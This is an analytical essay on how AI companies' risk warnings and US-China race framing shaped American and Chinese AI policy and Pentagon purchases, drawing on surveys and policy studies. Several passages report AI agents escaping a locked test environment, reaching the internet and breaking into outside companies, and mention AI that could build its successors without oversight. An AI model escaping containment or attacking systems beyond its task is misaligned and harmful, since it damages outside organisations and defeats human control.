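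Amodei's long essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and peace. He wrote it partly because his company's work on risk had led people to take him for a "doomer". He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply of advanced chips, keep them from adversaries and use AI to gain "robust military superiority". The coalition would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats this proposal and Aschenbrenner's "decisive" advantage as forms of an older idea, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 concept of a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough for complete world domination. Amodei's wording is softer and his coalition is meant to share, but its offer depends on having such a lead.

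The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns against building superintelligence, objected within weeks in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He argued that the strategy went against America's own security interests, whatever its ethics, mainly because nobody yet knew how to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. If he is right, the winner of the race could not control what it had built, and it would hardly matter which country got there first. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both accept that control is unsolved, but they disagree with Tegmark about whether whoever was ahead would have time to solve it.

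### How the "Manhattan Project" reached Congress

People in AI had compared their work to the atomic bomb project for years before anyone in government did. In 2019, Altman told a New York Times reporter that OpenAI's ambitions were on the scale of the Manhattan Project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the government could secure such an effort, says Silicon Valley's AI circles had long discussed the idea before Aschenbrenner's essay took it to the mainstream.

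Aschenbrenner meant something quite close to the original Manhattan Project. In a chapter called "The Project", he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the national security state would take charge of AGI, because no start-up could be trusted with it. Companies would work under the government much as defence contractors do. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* sets out his reasoning step by step. Once a country has spent something like $100 billion on computers to train one model, a spy who copies the finished model steals what all that money produced, so the government must protect it. The methods that make training cheaper are just as valuable, and they are in researchers' heads, so the researchers end up inside the secret project too.

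In November 2024, five months after the essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" its top recommendation to Congress, with the goal of "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted Congress to fund leading AI, cloud and data centre companies and allow long contracts with them, and the Defense Department to give their suppliers its highest priority rating. The government owned the original Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories and what they produced, whereas the commission's program would pay private firms to go faster without requiring them to hand over anything.

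How much Aschenbrenner's essay influenced the commission's recommendation is unclear. The essay came first, and the wording had been circulating among people the commissioners would have met. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was also advising the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military. But Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects security, and its members had been warning about Chinese technology for two decades. They would very likely have recommended something about AI in 2024 without the essay, though perhaps not about AGI or under that name. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had not shown that Beijing was racing to build AGI.

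Congress set up no such programme in the following year, but officials kept using the phrase. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, spoke in early 2025 of a second Manhattan Project. That November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a plan to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and data for scientific research, and his order compared its urgency and ambition to those of the original project. By then the comparison meant little more than a large national effort. Some people close to the industry had already turned against the idea. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, once head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned that an American bid for a monopoly on superintelligence would invite China to sabotage it.

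Some defence writers fully adopted the idea of a race to AGI. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a journal of the US Marine Corps University, credits AI researchers and the strategic defence community with urging policymakers to take the most powerful forms of AI seriously. It proposes a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" for winning the race and surviving the victory.

### What the companies asked for in 2025

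In February 2025 the White House invited comments, including from the companies, on a planned AI Action Plan. Trump had already made it US policy, in a January order, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", so anyone who wanted something from the plan had good reason to describe it as a way to beat China. On this occasion the government described AI as a race first, and the developers adopted that framing in their replies. One would expect the reverse order if the developers had persuaded the government to see AI that way.

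OpenAI told the White House in March that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and cited the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof. It asked, among other things, for the freedom to train models on copyrighted work without the owners' permission, a practice over which newspapers and authors were suing it. It warned that the race was "effectively over" if Chinese developers could use all the data and American ones could not. Google made similar requests about copyright, but complained that controls on chip exports could burden American cloud providers, including Google itself.

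Anthropic made the boldest prediction about capabilities, expecting AI to have the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027. It asked for stricter chip controls, government testing of models for national security risks, tighter security at laboratories, and 50 gigawatts of new electric power by 2027. It also wanted federal agencies to use much more AI.

The three companies all described China as a rival to beat but asked for different policies, and each request suited the company that made it. Export controls on chips cost Google money because it sells computing abroad. They help Anthropic, which sells no chips and whose Chinese competitors need them. The companies may still have believed what they wrote, since a firm can sincerely think that the country needs what the firm needs. But their agreement about China is weak evidence that they were right about it.

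### A warning in the words of a national security adviser

On 26 January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on the risks of AI. Quartz compared it to a threat assessment, and Amodei set it up much like one. He asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate and working many times faster than everyone else, appear somewhere in the world around 2027. He calls this the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought such AI could be one or two years away, though possibly longer. He then asks readers to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state. A competent official, he writes, would probably report "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century". In the terms of securitization theory, Amodei wrote the securitizing claim himself but attributed it to a hypothetical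 official.

He lists five kinds of danger: AI that pursues its own aims, small groups that use it to kill on a large scale, governments or companies that use it to seize power, mass unemployment, and side effects that nobody can foresee. Only some of these involve an adversary. He ranks those who might seize power, putting the Chinese Communist Party first because it combines strong AI, autocracy and a surveillance state. Democracies with strong AI come second, since they might turn it on their own citizens, and AI companies, including his own, come fourth.

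Amodei opposes selling chips, chip-making tools or data centres to China, and compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He wants democracies to use AI for defence and intelligence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and says fully autonomous weapons need great caution. He also wants laws that make companies disclose their tests and safety procedures, with stronger rules later if the evidence supports them.

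He did not ask for a slower pace. He called stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian states would carry on. At most, he saw room for a "slight moderation". He argued that chip controls would hold China back for a few years, and that democracies could "spend" that time on building AI more carefully. This repeats Aschenbrenner's safety argument, but it relies on export controls, whereas Aschenbrenner relied mostly on secrecy and speed.

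Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, developed that argument into a policy. It said that Chinese laboratories have excellent researchers but too few chips, and stay close by smuggling chips, renting data centres abroad and training their models on the answers of American ones (distillation). It cited an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic argued that America might keep a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington closed the loopholes. Otherwise, a close race would push companies on both sides to release models without proper testing. Anthropic was uneasy about the word "race" and preferred to speak of a contest with no finish line. It also hoped to talk to Chinese experts about safety, and thought these talks would go best if America had a large lead.

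That last point is doubtful, because China might not wait quietly while the gap grows. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America got the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. A government that expected to be helpless within two years would have reason to steal, spend or threaten more. The nearest precedent is not encouraging either. America's monopoly on the bomb between 1945 and 1949 did not bring Stalin to accept international control. Aschenbrenner prefers the later non-proliferation regime, which American power did help to uphold, but Washington negotiated it with a Soviet Union that had a large arsenal of its own. Bauschard also asks how a small lead in AI models would become military domination, and why factories, energy, minerals and alliances would matter so little.

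In June, Amodei made his strongest claim about military power in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that the AI he expected would be "the dominant source of military and economic power" for any nation. He wrote that a country with 100 million virtual geniuses could assign 10 million each to strategy, drone production and weapons research, and that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He wanted democracies to form a coalition to share chips among its members, deny them to adversaries, and jointly produce AI-powered drones and cyberdefences.

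In the same essay, he asks for the state to have more power over companies like his. He wants the government to require outside tests of the largest models, as it does for aircraft, and to be able to block a release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research done by AI that could make the other dangers worse. He could cite Anthropic's own Mythos Preview as evidence, whereas in January he mostly had to extrapolate.

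Some readers found the two halves hard to reconcile. A writer in Current Affairs thought it strange to explain how terrible a power is and then help to hand it to "the world's most lethal military machine". The writer also called Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies shockingly simple. Amodei would reply that autocracies will have the technology anyway, and that he wants limits on domestic use because he does not completely trust democracies. The strength of that reply depends on the limits, and a company can impose only those its customer accepts.

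### Asking to be slowed

On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a pause worldwide. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic justified the call by saying that its AI model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code and that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without much human oversight. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside companies.

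A week later, employees of the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and Willison (2026) later counted 1,324. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they wanted Washington to help build tools that could slow AI development if that became necessary. They were not yet asking anyone to slow down. OpenAI was just as conditional in its statement of support, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saying that "at some point in the future" the world might need to pace the advance. The capability in question was AI that speeds up AI research. The signers wanted an international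 effort, so they treated other countries as partners whose help they would need.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) dropped the condition: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Eight months earlier he had called any substantial slowing untenable. He said he had changed his position because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, as it helped to build the next generation of AI, and because he took the OpenAI break-ins as a sign of what was coming. In those break-ins, a swarm of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same disposition might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

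He also said he had not supported the pause that others proposed in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Researchers would have learned little from the extra time, and he compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he thought one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

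Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of development, with government help because some such agreements are legally difficult for competitors. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this plan into an outline for legislation, with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. It suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

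Amodei still cites competition with rival states in both texts. In September he promised that the United States could pace development without losing its lead, and he wanted to keep the chip controls while talking to China. In November he again rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". How much slowing he can ask for therefore depends on how far behind he thinks China is.

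The industry answered faster than the government. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, a newsletter on the business of AI, reported that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk had publicly agreed with the September essay by the evening of its release. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, had dissented two days before, and Parekh judged that Washington and Beijing had both declined. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, found policymakers' reactions mixed, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote in National Review that the November proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". This may be too gloomy, since officials took up inspections and a hotline sooner than limits on the pace of development. Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended steps like his embedded evaluators,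 and that Washington and Beijing agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### The charge of self-interest

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, made the best-known accusation in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Axios reported in December 2026 that he had also called the November plan regulatory capture. Regulatory capture happens when an industry turns the rules meant to restrain it to its own advantage. Large firms can do this by supporting rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. The Decoder reported in January that other critics also suspected Anthropic of this, and that still others objected to its $200 million Pentagon contract.

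Public records support part of Amodei's defence. The Californian and New York safety laws that Anthropic supported do not apply to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and the testing he proposed in June would cover only models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Start-ups would mostly be exempt. He writes that Anthropic speaks about risk even when this gets it "accused of hype", and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also rejects the idea, popular among other AI executives, that the industry needs better marketing. He says people worry about AI because they correctly see that the risks are real.

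The exemptions answer the simplest version of Sacks's charge, but not the question of whether a slowdown would favor the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. The company was preparing to go public and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. A rule that slows every company could help preserve their current ranking. But a waiting period before a new model is allowed to help build the next one holds back the leading company first and gives its rivals time to catch up. Parekh reports that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself, and a company that only wanted to protect its position could find ways to do so that slowed it less.

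The case that Anthropic is acting out of self-interest is stronger on China than on safety. Distillation lets competitors copy what Anthropic sells, and chip controls hold those competitors back. Willison notes that in July Anthropic did not sign an industry letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The company denied ever wanting to ban them, but repeated its warnings about authoritarian governments and called for a crackdown on distillation. Huang's opposition to chip controls is open to the same objection, because Nvidia would like to sell to China.

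Floyd's test, which compares the alarm with the action that follows it, has a mixed result here. Between 2023 and 2025 the companies warned of extinction while building as fast as they could, which led to suspicion that the warnings were advertising. Letting in evaluators and imposing a wait on themselves fit the alarm, although these steps are small beside it. They also came after a particular incident and a measurable speeding up of research, which is when one would expect a sincere person to change course. But the test works poorly for companies that say they must stay ahead to be careful, because almost any amount of building is consistent with that claim.

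### 1983 and now

| | Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1983 | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic to the White House, 2025 | Amodei on pacing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Computer scientist with two AI companies, and a science writer | Former OpenAI employee | Two AI companies | Head of an AI company |
| Rival | Japan | China | China | China, also a partner for talks |
| Promise | Computers that reason, and a new source of national wealth | Superintelligence and military dominance | Economic growth, and AI at Nobel level by early 2027 (Anthropic) | Cures for most major diseases in 5 to 10 years |
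| Danger | America loses its industry, then its defences | Lasting dictatorship, or new means of mass death | China takes the lead | People lose control of AI that builds AI |
| Request | A national research programme | Secure laboratories and a government project | Power supply, chip controls, copyright freedom (OpenAI), testing (Anthropic) | Inspections, speed limits and chip controls |
| Who profits | AI researchers and the makers of expert systems | His own investment fund | The companies that asked | Disputed: perhaps the leader, perhaps those catching up |

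Aschenbrenner, listed in the last row, started a fund after writing the essay. It invests in companies likely to gain from the growth of AI, and Fortune put its size at $1.5 billion in 2025. Unlike Feigenbaum, he profits if investors and governments act on his forecast, whether or not anyone buys a product from him.

The 1983 book and the recent texts all name a rival and a deadline, and claim that the nation's future depends on the outcome. Feigenbaum and McCorduck feared that Americans would not have the technology, but did not suggest that it might be dangerous to the people who built it. Today's developers also fear this danger, and some want a government to be able to stop their own products. Feigenbaum was promoting computers that did not exist, whereas by the summer of 2026 officials could read a developer's own account of losing control of AI agents that had broken into real companies.

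AI companies now depend less on military money than AI researchers did in Feigenbaum's day, when defence grants were their main source of funding. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over as much as two years, at a time when its sales were running at several billion dollars a year. By September 2026 it had been profitable for two quarters in a row. Such companies mostly want other things from the state: export controls, electricity permits, protection from copyright suits, a law that binds their competitors, and permission to agree with one another on a slower pace of development. In 1983 Feigenbaum had to convince Washington that AI would be valuable at all. In January Amodei described the trillions of dollars now at stake as a trap, because a prize that large makes even modest restraints hard to pass.

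## What studies of policy texts and survey experiments have found

The companies' texts describe AI both as a danger to everyone and as a contest with China, but we can't learn from them which description officials adopted. Some researchers have looked for an answer in the vocabulary of official documents. Others have shown people different messages and compared their reactions.

### Who names a rival and who names humanity

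Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells made the most detailed count, sorting security talk into threats and risks. Their 25 American texts came from government bodies, scientific organisations and other AI experts, and the press (CNN and The New York Times). They tagged passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization", taking most from securitization theory and adding others after a first reading. They counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

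The clearest contrast is between two official documents. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, "militarization" made up 10.67 per cent of all tags and "regulation" 3.34 per cent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, the shares were 1.60 and 20.32 per cent respectively.

This result is less surprising given that Congress had created the commission to study AI for national security and defence. The highest figure for "militarization", 43.7 per cent, comes from a 2020 paper on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which writes neutral background briefings for members of Congress. So the code seems to measure a document's subject more than its writers' aims.

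The codes that appear together are more informative. These are the counts for the whole collection:

| | with "risk" | with "threat" | with "catastrophic" | with "adversary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Militarization" | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 |
| "Regulation" | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 |

In these texts, nobody wrote about catastrophe and military uses in the same passage, and writers who discussed regulation hardly ever mentioned an adversary. We would expect at least some overlap if warnings of catastrophe were bringing military language with them. But a defence official could still draw a military conclusion from a scientist's warning and record it in a separate document, or not write it down at all.

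The technical experts mostly named humanity as what was under threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, which referred to humanity and to states in the plural. Defence and security bodies usually named a rival country as the threat, and so did some non-government writers. Aschenbrenner and Project 2025, a policy agenda that conservative think tanks wrote for the next Republican president, both called for protecting the "free world" from China.

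Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the pattern mainly to institutional mandates, with defence bodies looking for enemies and regulators looking for risks to manage. They also consider whether the party in power matters, since most of the threat-based documents date from President Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They call this inconclusive, because Trump's December 2020 order on AI in government is more like the Biden-era documents.

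The institutional explanation is consistent with the view that militaries reach their own conclusions regardless of what developers say. But the study classifies the report of the National Security Commission on AI as a government document, even though people who sold AI helped write it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle sat on it.

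The study's sample is also small, chosen by the researchers, and limited to one country. AI companies are not one of its three groups, so it cannot trace a phrase from a developer's essay into an official report. The texts end in 2024, before OpenAI and Anthropic combined talk of national rivalry and danger in their submissions to the White House. The study does not measure whether any document changed a policy or a budget, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells rely on theory and examples when they discuss consequences. In one useful example, if Washington made AI companies guard their models against Chinese spies, this would also keep the models from terrorists, so a measure against a rival can protect everybody.

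For *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) collected 7,187 Defense Department calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023, used software to group them by topic, and read selected series closely. They repeatedly found what they call the "one small problem" caveat, in which officials praise the progress so far, mention a remaining obstacle, and offer money to remove it. Moravec blamed researchers for the exaggeration of the 1970s, but in these documents the sponsor also makes the promises. Widder and colleagues conclude that the two sides enlist each other, with military priorities steering researchers while the technologies that laboratories promise shape those priorities. This is an interpretation of chosen examples, and a call for proposals records what officials hoped for, not what they paid for or received. Still, the study counts against the view that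 influence runs only from developers to the military.

### Beijing as the speaker

In China, the government itself seems to have done the most to persuade people that AI is a security matter. *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Zeng, 2021) analyses official Chinese statements on AI and argues that the central government presents it this way to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technological weakness, the Communist Party's concern for its own hold on power, and tension with other great powers all make the message more persuasive. Zeng thinks the strategy works at home but may damage Chinese AI by turning the industry inward.

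The audience here includes the developers, much as it did when the White House asked American companies for comments in 2025. Zeng's earlier article, *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020), explains why Beijing needs slogans. Local governments have much of the responsibility for economic growth and can adapt or ignore central instructions. A broad slogan gives them a reason to join in. President Xi has called for "core AI technologies" to be "firmly in our own hands", and a province can take that as support for industries it already wanted to subsidize.

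### AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

China is also a rare case in which a foreign company may have influenced a government without asking it for anything. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, an ancient Chinese board game. According to the Asia Society, more than 280 million Chinese people watched. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese world champion. The State Council, China's cabinet, finished its New Generation AI Development Plan on 8 July and published it on 20 July. The plan aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, and listed military security among many fields of application.

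The direct testimony comes from two professors who had advised the government on AI. Quartz's *China got a wake up call on AI* reports that they anonymously told The New York Times the Go defeats had played a part in the plan. CNAS (2017), on the site of a Washington defence think tank, reports that the same two professors said the games galvanized politicians, and it compares AlphaGo to Sputnik. Many later accounts of China's "Sputnik moment" rely on these two people, so the number of retellings adds little evidence.

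AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie came too late to have prompted China's July 2017 AI plan. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, from a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, describes a plan drafted by experts across the bureaucracy, who could hardly have started after the last game and finished in six weeks. The match against Lee Sedol, sixteen months before the plan, is more likely to have prompted it. But four central agencies had already issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, only two months after that match, which also seems too short a time for them to have started from nothing.

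Zeng's main evidence that AlphaGo did not cause the national plan is that provinces were issuing AI plans before AlphaGo's match with Lee. Fourteen provinces issued twenty such plans in 2015 and 2016. Eleven of the plans came out in 2015, and Guangdong's came out in February 2016, a month before the match. After the State Council issued the national plan, all fourteen provinces issued more plans of their own. Many of these were old plans with a new label, which let the provinces claim central money for what they were already doing. On this account, Beijing adopted a policy that had grown out of the provinces, mainly for economic reasons. The national plan set targets for the size of the industry, starting with 150 billion yuan by 2020. Eleven provinces then set targets that added up to 344 billion, more than double the national figure. Rogier Creemers, one of the plan's translators, likewise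 attributed it to the habits of central planning and rejected the idea that it was a moonshot.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Guangdong's document was a plan for "intelligent manufacturing" and only loosely an AI plan. In a 2021 interview with Chatham House, *Can China become the AI superpower?*, Zeng also called investment by provinces and industries before 2017 "minimal". If so, the provinces already had plans, but the national plan brought the attention and much of the capital, which AlphaGo could have influenced. The matches most likely helped to make an existing industrial policy a national priority, and perhaps sped it up. Saying more would require drafts or minutes from the State Council.

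DeepMind had won a game of Go in public, where anyone could check the result, without issuing a warning or making a sales pitch to Beijing. This fits the view that states respond to what they see working, but only loosely. A program that plays Go has no obvious military use, and Chinese viewers were probably impressed because a foreign machine had won at a Chinese game.

According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing an AI race to China date from the publication of China's 2017 plan. Washington could point to a foreign government's programme, as it had with Japan's in the 1980s, but this time a Western company's demonstration had probably contributed to that programme.

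*ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) argues that when OpenAI's ChatGPT became a worldwide success, Chinese officials worried about falling behind, but also about what such a program might say to Chinese citizens. They responded with rules for generative AI to protect domestic stability.

### Borrowed words: "safety" in military testing

Warnings about danger might also affect the military indirectly, through its tests. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI laboratories have adopted the terms of safety engineering but stripped them of their meaning, and that military systems will be less safe as a result. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

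Safety engineers first ask how much harm society will accept. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the level of risk in ordinary life. He thought technologists should estimate risks and democratic institutions should set the limit. Engineers then turn the limit into a maximum failure rate for each protective system. At the strictest level in common use, a system may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a particular system in a particular setting meets its required rate.

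Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with the laboratories' documents. Anthropic's safety policy calls for a case that a model will not try on its own to undermine safety measures or cause "large-scale catastrophe", but does not specify what probability would be acceptable or what counts as a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's framework treats a safety case as one of its precautions, whereas an engineer would use it to judge whether all the precautions together are enough. In computer security, "red-teaming" means staging an attack on an organisation to see whether it notices and copes, but in AI the term now usually means prompting a model to see whether it produces something harmful.

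They warn that a military official responsible for risk may see familiar words and assume that a system has met a familiar standard. They believe the race with China and talk of extinction make this mistake easier, because both seem to justify hurry.

The paper's careful comparison of definitions is its strongest part. Its claim about consequences rests on cases from other people's work, with no new data. The most relevant case is Task Force Lima, the Pentagon's group on generative AI, which evaluated models by their general capabilities instead of by established military safety procedures. It ended in December 2024 with the creation of a new unit for rapid experiments. The task force is an example of the practice the paper warns about, but the paper does not show that it got its approach from the laboratories' safety documents. The paper also describes Israel's use of poorly tested AI to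 choose targets in Gaza, which is serious evidence of careless use of AI in war but hardly bears on the word "safety". It also quotes the Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models had security flaws and were "not recommended for operational use cases", so at least one senior official was not misled.

Khlaaf and Myers West also call the laboratories' concern with dangerous capabilities speculative. That claim was easier to defend in April 2025 than after OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies in July 2026. Laboratories are right to test whether their models can break into computers, but the results are little evidence of whether the same models can reliably tell a tank from a bus. Khlaaf and Myers West's argument would be much stronger if someone found a case in which a military accepted a developer's evaluation in place of the usual tests when approving a system.

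### What warnings do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with their opening lines, about either AI as an existential risk, its present harms, or its benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone.

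Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or about 7 per cent of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple hypotheses.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether such warnings draw attention away from present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference that fell just short of significance after correction. In the larger third study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which was not significant. People in every group thought present harms more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent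 evidence of distraction, which seems fair for individual readers. But critics who complain of distraction are often thinking of newspapers and governments, which have limited space and staff, and a survey of individuals cannot test whether those are distracted.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and messages about risks to jobs and to children did best. If warnings about extinction do lead to military spending, it is probably not by frightening voters.

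### What a rival does to readers

The most relevant experiment on race framing is by Zhang and Dafoe. It was part of a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults and was published as GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Some people were given a message about staying ahead of China, others one about the dangers of an arms race, and others an appeal to common humanity. The messages mostly made little difference. Only the one about the dangers of an arms race changed support for military AI, lowering agreement that the United States should invest more in it by 27 per cent. That message was a warning about the race, however, which the 2023 statement on extinction left out. The survey also came before ChatGPT, when few respondents had given the subject much thought.

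Telling people that a rival is already building the weapons has a larger effect. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, in which 39 per cent supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. Support rose to 53 per cent if another country was developing them. Gallup's question presented the rival's programme as a fact, so the poll does not show who would have to announce it, or whether people would believe an AI company that did.

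Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43 per cent of Americans thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Many were unsure which country was ahead, but those who named a leader chose China by three to one. A message about the race may therefore have little effect in a survey experiment, because most people have already heard it.

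*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) studied behaviour rather than persuasion. Pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more immediately but built up a private risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The experiment found that the opponent's actions, early habits and fear of falling behind pushed people towards the unsafe choice, and that their attitudes to risk alone could not explain it. If defence officials behave similarly, the belief that their country is behind may matter more than anything developers say about the technology's dangers.

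None of these experiments tested defence officials, military buyers or members of Congress. The closest is a field experiment on American state legislators, Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023). Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 legislative offices. Some emails told a story, others gave expert information, and the control emails only described the organisation. Stories raised engagement by 34 per cent over the control, and expert information raised it by 28 per cent. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about a man whom police had wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, according to The Living Library. An ethical framing worked as well as an economic one.

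Engagement meant clicking on a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar. These actions take far less commitment than voting for a budget, and state legislators do not buy weapons. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy responded more. This is a correlation, since that experience was not randomly assigned, but it is consistent with the idea that claims about AI persuade most easily where people have the least experience with it.

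## What the US military has bought from AI companies, and what came of it

Defence officials' purchases are better evidence of what persuades them than a survey of the public. The Pentagon's current run of AI purchases began in April 2017, when Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven to use software to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. Military drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Image recognition had improved quickly since about 2012, so commercial laboratories already had programs that could do part of the job. Work had publicly worried for years about Chinese and Russian technology, but he signed the Maven memo three months before China published its national AI plan.

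Google kept its Maven contract quiet rather than promoting it. When employees found out in 2018, about 4,000 signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and a dozen or so resigned. Managers had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. Google chose not to renew it and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Palantir took on much of the work. In 2024 the Army gave it a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, which puts satellite images, drone video and intelligence reports on one map so that officers can choose targets. A year later the Defense Department raised the contract's ceiling to about $1.3 billion.

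### How the companies' own bans came off

Most companies that make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, began with rules against military work. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, but still forbade customers to develop weapons with its models. Anthropic made exceptions for some government agencies that year, and in November began supplying Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir. Meta opened its Llama models to the American military the same month. Google deleted its pledge on weapons in February 2025. Hassabis and a colleague explained the change by citing global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead in AI.

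Google's explanation is an unusual use of race framing. The Pentagon had been trying to buy Google's technology since 2017, so the people who needed convincing were Google's employees and the public, who had objected the last time. Talk of a rival can therefore increase military use of AI by making developers willing to sell it, as well as by making officials want to buy it.

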